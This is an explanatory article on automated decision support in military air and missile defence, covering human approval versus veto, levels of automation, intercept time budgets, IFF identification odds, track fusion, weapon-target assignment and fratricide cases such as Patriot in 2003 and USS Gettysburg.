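# Automated decision support in military vehicles, aircraft and missile defence: speed, human override and automation surprise

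## What these systems do and what role people have in them

Military vehicles, ships, aircraft and missile batteries use software that detects and identifies objects, recommends a response and in some cases carries it out. Armed forces rely on it because an incoming missile can leave a crew too little time to collect the evidence, weigh it and respond by hand. Much of this software consists of *decision support systems*, which fuse data, classify objects or recommend actions but leave the choice to a person. For example, a ship's console may rank approaching aircraft by threat and propose a weapon against each. Other software fires weapons, brakes a vehicle or pulls an aircraft up by itself.

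Air-defence systems can differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose the computers in two batteries with identical radars and interceptors both classify an approaching object as a hostile missile and recommend shooting it down. The first battery displays the recommendation on a screen and fires only if an operator presses a button, while the second starts a countdown and fires when it ends unless an operator presses a button.

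Some systems cannot fire until a person approves, which is commonly called *human in the loop*, while others fire unless a person stops them in time, which is called *human on the loop*. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the first "management by consent" and the second "management by exception". The US Army's Patriot missile system offers both, and according to them the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in automatic mode.

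An operator may fail to press a button because another object needs attention, the evidence looks ambiguous, or a radio call to check has gone unanswered. If the system needs approval to fire, the interceptor then stays on its launcher and a real missile may get through. If the system fires unless the operator vetoes it, the interceptor launches and may hit a friendly aircraft. The choice between the two arrangements therefore determines which mistake an overloaded crew will make by default.

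### The crew's work and its vocabulary

An air-defence operator works from *tracks*, the system's running records of each detected object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. When a ship's radar picks up a helicopter, the combat system opens a track for it and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. One input to that label is *IFF* (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code identifying it as friendly. An *engagement* consists of selecting a target, firing a weapon at it and assessing the result. *Fratricide*, also called friendly fire, is the shooting of one's own or allied forces.

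The crew's role has changed with the weapons. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, trace the change from the age of guns, when units put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles cost too much to use that way. From the mid-1950s the task was to choose the right unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each intruder, and computers took over part of that choice. The Army's Missile Minder system could recommend which units should engage which threats. Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved such logic into the weapon itself. Operators who had once fought targets one at a time now managed a pool of resources.

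Work in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed is called *supervisory control*. A Patriot control station, for example, has a crew of three. Two of them, an officer and an assistant, work directly with the automation, following its tracks and stepping in where they judge it wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) was early to identify the job's odd combination of very high responsibility and very little to do. The few tasks that remain are also difficult. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) define the work in air defence as understanding how the mission, the system's settings and one's own role fit together, setting the system up accordingly, reading its data and cues correctly, responding to them, and adapting when conditions change.

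A person intervenes through an *override*, an action that stops, reverses or replaces what the automation is doing, such as an officer cancelling a launch countdown. Some overrides demand more of the person than others. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses a self-parking car to distinguish three kinds: the driver can pause the manoeuvre and let it resume, take the wheel and park by hand, or change a threshold so that the car turns back sooner. The equivalents at a missile console would be holding fire on one track, running the engagement manually, and tightening the criteria by which the software labels a track hostile. Taking over by hand also involves a delay, called *takeover time*, which runs from an alert or failure until the person has effective control. If a helicopter's autopilot cuts out in cloud, takeover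 time ends when the pilot has steadied the aircraft, well after reaching the stick.

Three terms help describe how problems arise between operators and automation. A *mode* is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input or event. For example, a ship's self-defence gun may respond to a new hostile track by prompting the operator in one mode and by firing in another. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another, as when a gunner expects a prompt but a colleague on the previous watch left the gun in automatic. An *automation surprise* occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. For example, a drone may turn for home after losing its data link when its operator expects it to keep circling.

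The remaining two terms concern automated advice. *Automation bias* is relying on that advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence. An operator shows this bias by firing because the screen labels a track "hostile", without checking its speed and height. A lookout shows it by no longer scanning the horizon because no alarm has sounded. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a tank commander might switch off a missile-warning system after one false alarm, even though it detects launches far better than he does.

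Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Poor awareness of the current mode scored 4.3, and automation bias scored 3.0, near the bottom. These scores reflect the interviewees' concerns and do not measure how often errors occur. The specialist tacticians, who know the system best, were more concerned about automation bias than the other interviewees, though the groups were too small to compare statistically. Automation bias may have ranked low because people who accept advice without thinking are badly placed to notice that they do.

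### Four functions, ten levels

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation by function, as a device independently accomplishing something that a human used to do. A weapon system performs many functions, and a designer can automate some and not others, so it seems more useful to ask which functions are automated than whether the weapon is automatic.

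The usual way of dividing them comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separate four:

- gathering information, as when a radar searches the sky and follows what it finds;
- analysing it, as when software merges the reports of several sensors into one track and assigns an identity;
- choosing, which in air defence means deciding whether to engage, with which launcher and in what order;
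- acting, which means launching and guiding the missile.

Each function can have its own degree of automation, which most writers describe using an older scale. The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which describes ten ways of dividing work between operator and computer when controlling remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The original table ran to three pages. The version below follows the shorter wording that Hawley and colleagues adapted from a later book by Sheridan.

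| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choosing among the few and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time | Vetoing within that time |
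| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Approval sits at level 5 and the veto at level 6. Between these levels, an operator's silence changes from refusal to permission. Going from a long list of options to a short one is also a single step, because the numbers rank the levels without measuring how much is at stake between them.

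According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale's inventors proposed it to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and later critics faulted it for failing to guide designers, which it was never meant to do. A more practical weakness is that a single number for a whole weapon doesn't show which of the four functions it describes. The scale is much more informative when applied to each function separately.

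A single weapon system can automate some steps and leave others to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which, under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Errors on a tracking task were significantly higher under fully manual control than under either partial or full automation. On a monitoring task, however, pilots responded faster under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release, basing this on measured performance rather than ethics or law. However, tracking error and response time reflect how busy and alert a pilot is, and do not measure how often a pilot would notice that the computer had identified the wrong target.

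Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a similar split for military command and control. They advise highly automating the gathering and analysis of information when operators supervise several robotic vehicles, and they treat the level of decision automation as a separate setting. Cummings and colleagues list the problems with going too far in either direction. With too much automation, people lose skill and awareness of the situation, the software performs poorly in events it wasn't designed for, and operators take longer to diagnose a failure and take over. With too little, routine tasks under time pressure overload the operator's memory, and human biases and inconsistency return.

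### When a recommendation works as a decision

Requiring a person to fire manually after automatic analysis is sometimes a safeguard, but that person relies on the analysis to decide. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft hostile and the operator has time to read only the label, approving the shot adds no judgment, and the software's recommendation is in effect the decision. Herrmann calls review a precondition for continuous human control, since people can react only to errors they have seen.

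Time, the display and the number of weapons supervised all limit what an operator can do. Cummings and colleagues describe two screens for matching missiles to missions. One showed the details and left most of the work to the operator, while the other showed a graphical summary after a search algorithm had narrowed the options. In preliminary results, military users found that the detailed screen caused too much work and that the summary left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. Condensing the information lets operators approve a plan quickly but removes details they need to check it. In a simulation of Tomahawk missile control that Cummings and colleagues cite, operators who supervised 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those who supervised 8 or 12, although they gave only high-level instructions and did not steer the missiles by hand.

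US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. AI-assisted systems helped it reach that pace, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. People could spend longer than 86 seconds on each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may choose targets long before a campaign begins, but careful checking at that pace takes a great many people. More such software is on its way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Those projects' tasks included identifying targets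 and improving tactical decisions, both of which come before anyone fires a weapon. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

A crew with a veto, several minutes and an independent means of identification may exercise more judgment than a crew that has to approve within three seconds. The formal difference between veto and approval still matters, most of all when the crew is overwhelmed, because the default then determines what happens.

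US policy draws the line at the same step. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes operator-supervised systems. A battery that fires unless stopped is therefore an autonomous weapon in US terms, even if an attentive crew is supervising it. An earlier Department of Defense text of the directive allowed such supervised weapons for local defence of manned bases and platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, but never to select people as targets.

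Horowitz, who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon, says the directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase had never appeared in the department's policy. With a further update pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people still routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous".

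### The platforms and where the evidence comes from

Three types of military system use this kind of automation for different functions. On ground vehicles and ships, it shoots down incoming rockets and missiles, picks out targets for gunners and controls steering. In aircraft, it controls flight and sometimes prevents a crash, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does when a pilot fails to pull up. In air and missile defence, it covers every step from radar detection to launch, and the choice between requiring a person to approve a launch and only letting them veto it is most pressing there.

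Much of what researchers know about people in these roles comes from two civil fields. Civil aviation supplies most of the evidence on mode confusion and automation surprise, because airline pilots have supervised complex autopilots for decades and accident investigators publish their findings. Automated driving supplies most of the measurements of takeover time, from experiments in which a car hands control back to a driver who has been doing something else. The comparison has limits, because no enemy is trying to deceive an airliner's instruments, and a driver who looks up can usually see the obstacle, whereas a missile operator may have only the track to look at.

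## How much time an engagement leaves for a human decision

An air-defence crew can begin to judge an incoming object once the radar holds a steady track of it, and has to finish while an interceptor can still reach the object at a safe distance. A few distances and speeds determine the length of that interval:

T = (Rd − Rk)/vt − Rk/vi − tt

In the formula, T is the time left for a decision, Rd is the distance at which the radar detects the target, and Rk is the shortest distance at which the crew can accept an interception. The target flies at speed vt and the interceptor at an average speed vi, while tt is the delay before the radar confirms the track. T equals the time the target needs to fly from detection to the interception point, minus the interceptor's flight time and the tracking delay. The crew has to read the display, check the object's identity, call someone by radio and press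 the button within that time. If T is negative, even an instant decision comes too late to intercept the target at an acceptable distance.

### A ship and a sea-skimming missile

A missile flying just above the waves is hidden by the curve of the Earth until it crosses the *radar horizon*, the greatest distance at which a radar beam can reach an object at a given height. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from a US Navy radar handbook, gives this distance in nautical miles as 1.23 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna and missile heights in feet. In kilometres, the distance is about 4.12(√h1 + √h2), where h1 and h2 are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres.

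With an antenna 16 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the horizon is about 25.7 km away. Suppose the crew must hit the missile at least 5 km out, the interceptor averages 0.9 km/s and tracking takes 8 seconds. A missile flying at 0.3 km/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 69 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 5 km point. Subtracting 5.6 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 8 for tracking leaves about 55 seconds for a decision. At 1 km/s, the missile covers the same distance in under 21 seconds, and the crew has about 7 seconds to decide.

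When the missile's speed rises a little more than threefold, the time to decide falls from 55 seconds to 7, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. Seven seconds would be too short for a 15-second veto window like the one Patriot operators have in automatic mode. At about 1.5 km/s, no time is left to decide.

These figures are high estimates of the crew's time, since they assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman list several ways to delay detection, including jamming the radar and shaping the missile to reflect less radar energy. For each kilometre of detection range lost, the crew loses more than 3 seconds against the slower missile and 1 second against the faster one.

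### What a second shot costs

An interceptor can miss, and a crew may want to see the result before firing again. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to recognise a miss and launch another interceptor. To hit the slower missile at 5 km, the second interceptor has to launch when the missile is 6.7 km away, so the first interception attempt has to happen at 9.7 km or farther. Using 9.7 km as Rk cuts T from 55 seconds to 35, so the crew has about 20 seconds less to decide on its first shot if it wants to keep the option of a second. Against the missile flying at 1 km/s, the same plan gives T = −26 seconds, so neither a crew nor a computer on that ship could carry it out.

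The crew can also launch a second interceptor without waiting for the result of the first. If the two leave 5 seconds apart, T falls by only 5 seconds, to 50 against the slower missile and 2 against the faster. Boord and Hoffman work through a similar case with a radar that detects the target at 56 km and a system that reacts in 10 seconds. When the target and the interceptor both fly at Mach 1, they meet 26 km out. The same interceptor meets a Mach 3 target at 11 km, and a second one launched 5 seconds later arrives only 1.2 seconds after the first, so nobody could watch the first miss before deciding to fire the second.

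Firing in pairs saves time, but it commits the crew to both shots with one judgment, which is worse if the target turns out to be friendly. It also empties the magazine faster. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* puts the price of a Standard missile, which US destroyers use against aircraft and missiles, at up to $4 million.

### Many missiles at once

If each decision takes 10 seconds, there is time for five in 55 seconds. If twenty missiles cross the horizon together, fifteen get no human decision. Sharing the time equally would give each missile less than 3 seconds. A ship that needs human approval for every shot would fire at only five missiles, while a ship that fires unless a human stops it would engage all twenty as far as its launchers allowed, fifteen of them without any human check.

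The spacing between missiles greatly affects whether a crew has time to decide. Boord and Hoffman distinguish *stream raids*, in which missiles follow one another along the same path, from *azimuth raids*, in which they arrive together from several directions. A crew that takes 10 seconds per decision can keep up with a stream of missiles 10 seconds apart for as long as it can concentrate. If the missiles are 5 seconds apart, the crew falls 5 seconds further behind with each one and runs out of time after the tenth.

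Adding operators or automating the decision helps only until the launcher becomes the bottleneck. Launchers usually fire one missile at a time, and with 5 seconds between launches a ship can fire only about a dozen interceptors in 55 seconds.

Instead of deciding on each target in a large raid, commanders can authorise the system in advance to engage every track that meets certain conditions, such as a steep descent towards the defended area and no IFF reply. One decision then covers twenty missiles, and the crew can use its 55 seconds to look for a track that doesn't belong. However, most of the human judgment comes before anyone has seen the targets.

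The US Army's manual for Patriot lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Against ballistic missiles, and missiles that home in on radars, crews may choose either mode and typically choose automatic. The division makes sense because a cruise missile can fly much like a friendly jet, while a ballistic missile falls towards the battery at several times the speed of sound, which few friendly objects do.

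Deciding in advance works only if the commander has correctly guessed what will be in the sky. Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 prepared for heavy missile attacks. According to a Defense Science Board count cited by Brookings, in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If software misread one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would produce 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones.

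### Reaction times in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Defense One (2025) counts 170 attacks on US Navy warships over 15 months. Many of them left crews very little time to respond.

The shortest decision times that officers have described are for anti-ship ballistic missiles, which arrive from high above at about five times the speed of sound. In a February 2024 CBS television report (transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*), Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason said his ship could see such missiles one to two minutes before they arrived, so the captain has between 8 and 25 per cent of the warning time to decide. Tracking and the interceptor's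 flight take up much of the rest.

Jeremy Robertson, the commander of USS Carney, gave a similar range of 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time his crew had to make sure that the missile was inbound and within reach, and that no sailor was on the open deck. Some of the time went to procedure, leaving less for judging the target. All these figures come from officers speaking to journalists, and measured times from the ships' own records might differ.

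Cruise missiles fly lower and more slowly. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of about 1,100 km/h, or 0.3 km/s, for one Houthi type, which matches the slower missile in the ship example. Officials said in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* that US destroyers had usually shot such missiles down at eight miles or more. At eight miles, a missile flying at that speed is about 42 seconds from impact.

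On 30 January 2024 a Houthi missile got within about a mile of USS Gravely, some 5 seconds from impact, before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Phalanx is an automated, radar-guided gun for targets that have got past the longer-range weapons. An official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the ship had relied on Phalanx. A crew can hardly make a decision in the last 5 seconds, so any useful human choice about the gun has to come earlier, when someone sets its mode.

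The raids seldom came close to saturating a ship's defences for long. Nieberg reports that USS Laboon, with help from carrier aircraft, shot down 17 drones and missiles over 10 hours on 26 December 2023, an average of one every 35 minutes. At that rate, crews could generally decide on each target separately, although several may have arrived close together.

Many of the engagements also protected other vessels. In April 2024, for example, HMS Diamond shot down a ballistic missile that US Central Command thought was aimed at a merchant ship, Janes reported. The formula assumes that the missile flies straight at the defending ship. When the missile heads for another vessel, the interceptor may have farther to fly, leaving less time for the decision.

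### From a fraction of a second to an hour

An engagement contains many decisions, so a longer warning doesn't guarantee that people will make them. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided one engagement into 17 decisions. If the time is split evenly, a 58.7-minute warning allows nearly three and a half minutes per decision, and a 1.5-minute warning allows about 5 seconds. They simulated the 1.5-minute case only with every decision automated, and the defence finished in time in 835 of 1,000 runs.

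In their intermediate case, with 9.7 minutes of warning, Jones and colleagues first gave less automation to steps where a mistake could do more harm, and left the check for nearby friendly forces largely to a person. The defence ran out of time in all 1,000 runs. It succeeded in every run once they raised the automation of six steps, including the check for friendly forces, which they had rated as high risk.

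However, Jones and colleagues assumed the decision times in their simulation instead of measuring them, and treated every detection and shot as certain to succeed. The 9.7 minutes also don't follow from the radar range and missile speed they list, which would give about 23 minutes. Their result illustrates how a time budget can force automation, but it provides little evidence of how fast real crews are.

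The table combines their figures with the Red Sea accounts and the ship example. The shortest time is for active protection systems, which shoot down grenades and missiles just before they hit a vehicle.

| Situation | Time | What the time covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active protection against a rocket grenade fired from 100 m | About 0.3 seconds | Firing to impact | Arithmetic, at an assumed 300 m/s |
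| Ship against a sea-skimming missile at 1 km/s | About 7 seconds | Decision only | Time-budget formula |
| Ship against a ballistic missile | 9 to 15 seconds | Captain's decision | Cooper and Smith, in Rev |
| Ship against a sea-skimming missile at 0.3 km/s | About 55 seconds | Decision only | Time-budget formula |
| Hypersonic missile seen by a ship's radar at 310 km | 1.5 minutes | Detection to impact | Jones and colleagues |
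| Intercontinental missile seen by a warning radar at 4,828 km | About 11 minutes | Detection to impact | Radar range from Jones and colleagues, at an assumed 7 km/s |
| Fast drone seen by the same warning radar | 58.7 minutes | Detection to impact | Jones and colleagues |

When the available time is measured from detection to impact, a person has only part of it to decide. A defence that tries to hit an intercontinental missile while its motors are still burning has much less than 11 minutes.

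### Gaining time and spending it

Against a sea-skimming missile, the best way to gain time is to raise the radar. A stronger radar doesn't help while the missile is below the horizon. Even against a visible target, Boord and Hoffman calculate that doubling the range takes 16 times the power. Raising the example ship's antenna from 16 m to 64 m would push the horizon out to 42 km and double the time against the slower missile to 110 seconds, but a ship can hardly carry a mast that tall. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 m above the ship has a horizon about 235 km away. If it can detect the missile at that distance and pass the track to the ship, T rises to more than 12 minutes against the slower missile and 3.6 minutes against the faster one.

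Shared tracks depend on equipment that can fail. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that on the night in December 2024 when the cruiser shot down the US Navy jet, the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems and the data link had been unreliable. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Longer range also means more friendly and civilian aircraft to identify, since a radar with nine times the range covers more than eighty times the area.

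Earlier warning can help even without longer radar range. Defense One reports that in the six to nine hours before USS Stockdale entered danger, its crew used analysis from an onshore headquarters at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics. In the CBS report, Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said that Houthi surveillance drones often appeared 5 or 10 minutes before a missile attack. A crew that recognises this pattern can clear the deck and identify friendly aircraft before the missile appears, leaving the last seconds for judging the target.

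Commanders can also use the extra time to take more shots. In the aircraft example, the crew has 3.6 minutes to decide about the missile flying at 1 km/s if it accepts an interception at 5 km. That is enough time to radio a contact whose identity is in doubt and wait for an answer. If the commander instead wants the first interception 100 km out, to leave room for more shots, the interceptor has to launch almost two minutes before it meets the missile, which leaves 16 seconds to decide.

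## How a radar track becomes a firing decision

By the time a crew considers firing, software has already registered an object, calculated its course and assigned it a probable identity. US doctrine divides the engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Jones and colleagues built these steps into their simulation. Each step relies mainly on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can look like an established fact by the time it reaches the crew.

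Suppose a friendly jet with a broken transponder is flying home towards a missile battery, while two enemy cruise missiles approach from another direction. The battery has two interceptors ready.

### Detection, tracking and merging

The software reports radar echoes stronger than a set threshold and discards weaker ones. A low threshold finds small or distant targets sooner but also lets in birds, rain and electronic interference. A high threshold shortens detection range, which leaves less time to respond. The operator normally sees only the echoes that pass, so a missile with a weak echo doesn't appear on the screen, while strong interference can look like an object. Radar interference produced the false missile track behind one of Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire shootings, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of his 35 years working on the system.

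To update a track after each detection, a common method predicts where the object should be and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + g × (measurement − prediction)

The gain g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the software moves the track from the predicted position toward the measured one. If the jet flies at 250 m/s and the radar measures its position every two seconds, the software predicts that it will be 500 m farther on. If the radar then measures 540 m and g is 0.5, the track moves to 520 m. A small gain smooths out noise but makes the track lag when the jet turns, while a large gain follows the turn but makes the course jitter. The operator sees a tidy symbol with a speed and heading. When two aircraft cross close together, the software may assign each one's next detections to the other's track, so a "friendly" label on one track then marks the wrong aircraft.

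If several sensors detect the jet, the software must determine whether their reports describe the same object. Suppose the battery's own radar has a typical error of 100 m, a distant radar has a typical error of 300 m, and their reports are 400 m apart. Two reports of the same object would typically differ by √(100² + 300²), or about 316 m, so a 400 m gap is not unusual and the software would probably merge the reports. Weighting each report by the inverse square of its error gives the battery's radar nine times the influence of the distant one and reduces the typical error of the combined position to about 95 m.

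The operator now sees one symbol instead of two. If the software has merged two different aircraft, it may give an enemy aircraft the identity of a friendly one. If it has failed to merge two reports of one jet, the jet appears twice, and the duplicate may lack the identity that someone has already assigned. The software can also wrongly treat reports from two command posts as independent confirmation when both are forwarding the same radar's report.

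### Why a missing IFF reply proves little

The software next compares the track with evidence about who is flying the aircraft. In civil air traffic control, a second radar antenna on top of the main one sends a signal to each aircraft's transponder, which replies with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The controller's screen shows both beside the track (European Security & Defence, 2022). Military identification friend or foe (IFF) works similarly but adds encrypted codes, such as the older Mode 4 and the newer Mode 5. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy would need the current code to produce one.

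An aircraft may fail to answer an identification query for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the previous day's code. The aircraft's body may block the signal, or the missile battery's equipment may be faulty. Civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes.

Suppose 1,000 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft pass a battery, and 95 per cent of the friendly ones but none of the hostile ones reply correctly. That leaves 50 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft without a correct reply, so each of these has only a one in six chance of being hostile. Even if 99 per cent of the friendly aircraft replied correctly, the chance would be one in two. In the first case, the lack of a correct reply raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent, but the chance starts very low because most aircraft are friendly.

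Other evidence can narrow the odds:

- Flight profile: speed, height and manoeuvres, which set ballistic missiles apart from jets much more clearly than cruise missiles.
- Air corridors, the routes that commanders set aside for friendly aircraft. A damaged jet may leave its corridor, or a battery may hold an outdated map of the routes.
- Shared data, such as an identity that another unit has sent over a data link. One unit's wrong label can spread this way until it looks like general agreement.

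Suppose 90 per cent of the hostile aircraft fly outside the corridors, but only 5 per cent of the friendly ones do. Among the silent aircraft, that would leave 9 enemies and two or three friends off route, so a silent, off-route aircraft would have a 78 per cent chance of being hostile. This calculation assumes that transponder faults and navigation problems occur independently, but battle damage can cause both. If half of the silent friends are also off course, there are 25 of them against 9 enemies, and the probability falls to 26 per cent. Software that treats the two clues as independent would badly overestimate the chance that the jet in the example is hostile.

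US commanders knew that IFF procedures needed improvement. A November 2001 directive required the services to strengthen their use of Mode 4. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) set out common procedures three months before the invasion of Iraq.

Patriot can assign identities automatically or leave the task to the operator. An early U.S. Army manual lists this setting separately from the one for firing, so a crew can keep control of firing while software classifies tracks as hostile. The operator sees the result as a label on the track. Hawley assigns people the task of adding outside information at this stage, such as a radio message that a damaged jet is returning. The software can't use that message unless someone enters it.

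### Ranking threats and assigning interceptors

Suppose the software labels the jet hostile. It then ranks the three tracks by how soon each will arrive and what each could hit. Distance alone is a poor guide because an object 60 km away at 1 km/s arrives in 60 seconds, while one 30 km away at 0.3 km/s takes 100 seconds. The operator sees an ordered list and may never look closely at the items near the bottom. A wrong classification distorts the order because the software predicts a missile's path differently from an aircraft's.

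Choosing which interceptors to fire at which threats is the *weapon-target assignment problem*. In its standard form, the task is to minimise

Σi Vi Πj (1 − pij)^xij

Vi is the value at risk from threat i, pij is the probability that one interceptor of type j destroys that threat, and xij is the number of type j interceptors fired at it. The product is the probability that the threat survives every shot, if the shots succeed or fail independently. Multiplying this probability by Vi gives the expected loss from that threat, and the sum is the total expected loss from all threats.

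In the example, A is the jet, which appears to be heading for a headquarters, and B and C are the cruise missiles. The interceptors are on different launchers, so their chances of hitting a target differ.

| Threat | Value at risk | Interceptor 1 | Interceptor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With no shots fired, the expected loss is 21. Two interceptors and three threats allow nine firing plans, with these expected losses:

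| | Interceptor 2 at A | Interceptor 2 at B | Interceptor 2 at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor 1 at A | 11.6 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| Interceptor 1 at B | 8.4 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Interceptor 1 at C | 11.3 | 16.7 | 18.1 |

The best plan fires interceptor 1 at B and interceptor 2 at A, and leaves C alone. An operator who took the best single shot first would fire interceptor 1 at A. Interceptor 2 would then be best used against C, and the expected loss would be 11.2, a third more than under the best plan. Interceptor 1 is only slightly better than interceptor 2 against A, but it is the only good weapon against B. People under pressure can easily miss such trade-offs. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats there are about 10^26 plans, so practical software looks for a good plan quickly instead of checking them all.

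The optimum depends on correct labels, however. The jet is friendly, so the value at risk from A is really zero, and the best plan is to fire at B and C, with an expected loss of 3.6. The software's plan does not fire at C, which raises the expected loss to 5.4, and it has a 70 per cent chance of shooting down the jet. The formula includes no penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft or for using interceptors. Another shot can never increase the sum, so this version always favours firing every interceptor unless a designer adds a penalty for each one used or reserves some for the next raid.

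The operator may see only the recommended pairings. The pairing of interceptor 2 with A does not show that the jet's identification is based on a missing reply and a departure from its corridor.

### Firing and assessment

After launch, the radar guides the interceptor towards the track's predicted position. Some interceptors then search for the target with their own seekers. Patriot's PAC-3 missile switches on its seeker as it approaches the target, then destroys the target by hitting it. Hawley explains that if the original track was false, the seeker may find a real aircraft nearby. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but they need a reason to doubt the track and enough time to act.

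To assess a shot, the software checks whether the target's track has broken up, slowed or disappeared. If the radar keeps tracking debris from a destroyed missile, the system can prompt a second shot. If the radar loses a missile that the interceptor missed, the software can record a hit, and the missile gets through. If the interceptor hits a friendly jet, the screen shows a successful engagement, because the software checks whether the target was destroyed, not whether it was hostile.

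### The human role in Patriot, Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Patriot's radar detects and classifies objects in both of the system's firing modes. The semi-automatic mode fires only with an operator's approval, while the automatic mode fires unless an operator vetoes it. Hawley regards the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence its logic while it runs. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

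The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to run the engagement. A battery in automatic mode still holds fire while its launchers are on standby, but returning a launcher to ready can trigger a shot immediately, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, lets a crew write firing rules in advance. A rule might cover any unidentified track that approaches from a certain direction, below a set height and above a set speed. According to public descriptions, a matching track can either produce a recommendation or trigger a launch that the crew can still stop, depending on the setting. A captain can therefore allow more automation against sea-skimming missiles than against aircraft. However, a rule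 that suited one area may match a friendly helicopter after the ship moves to another.

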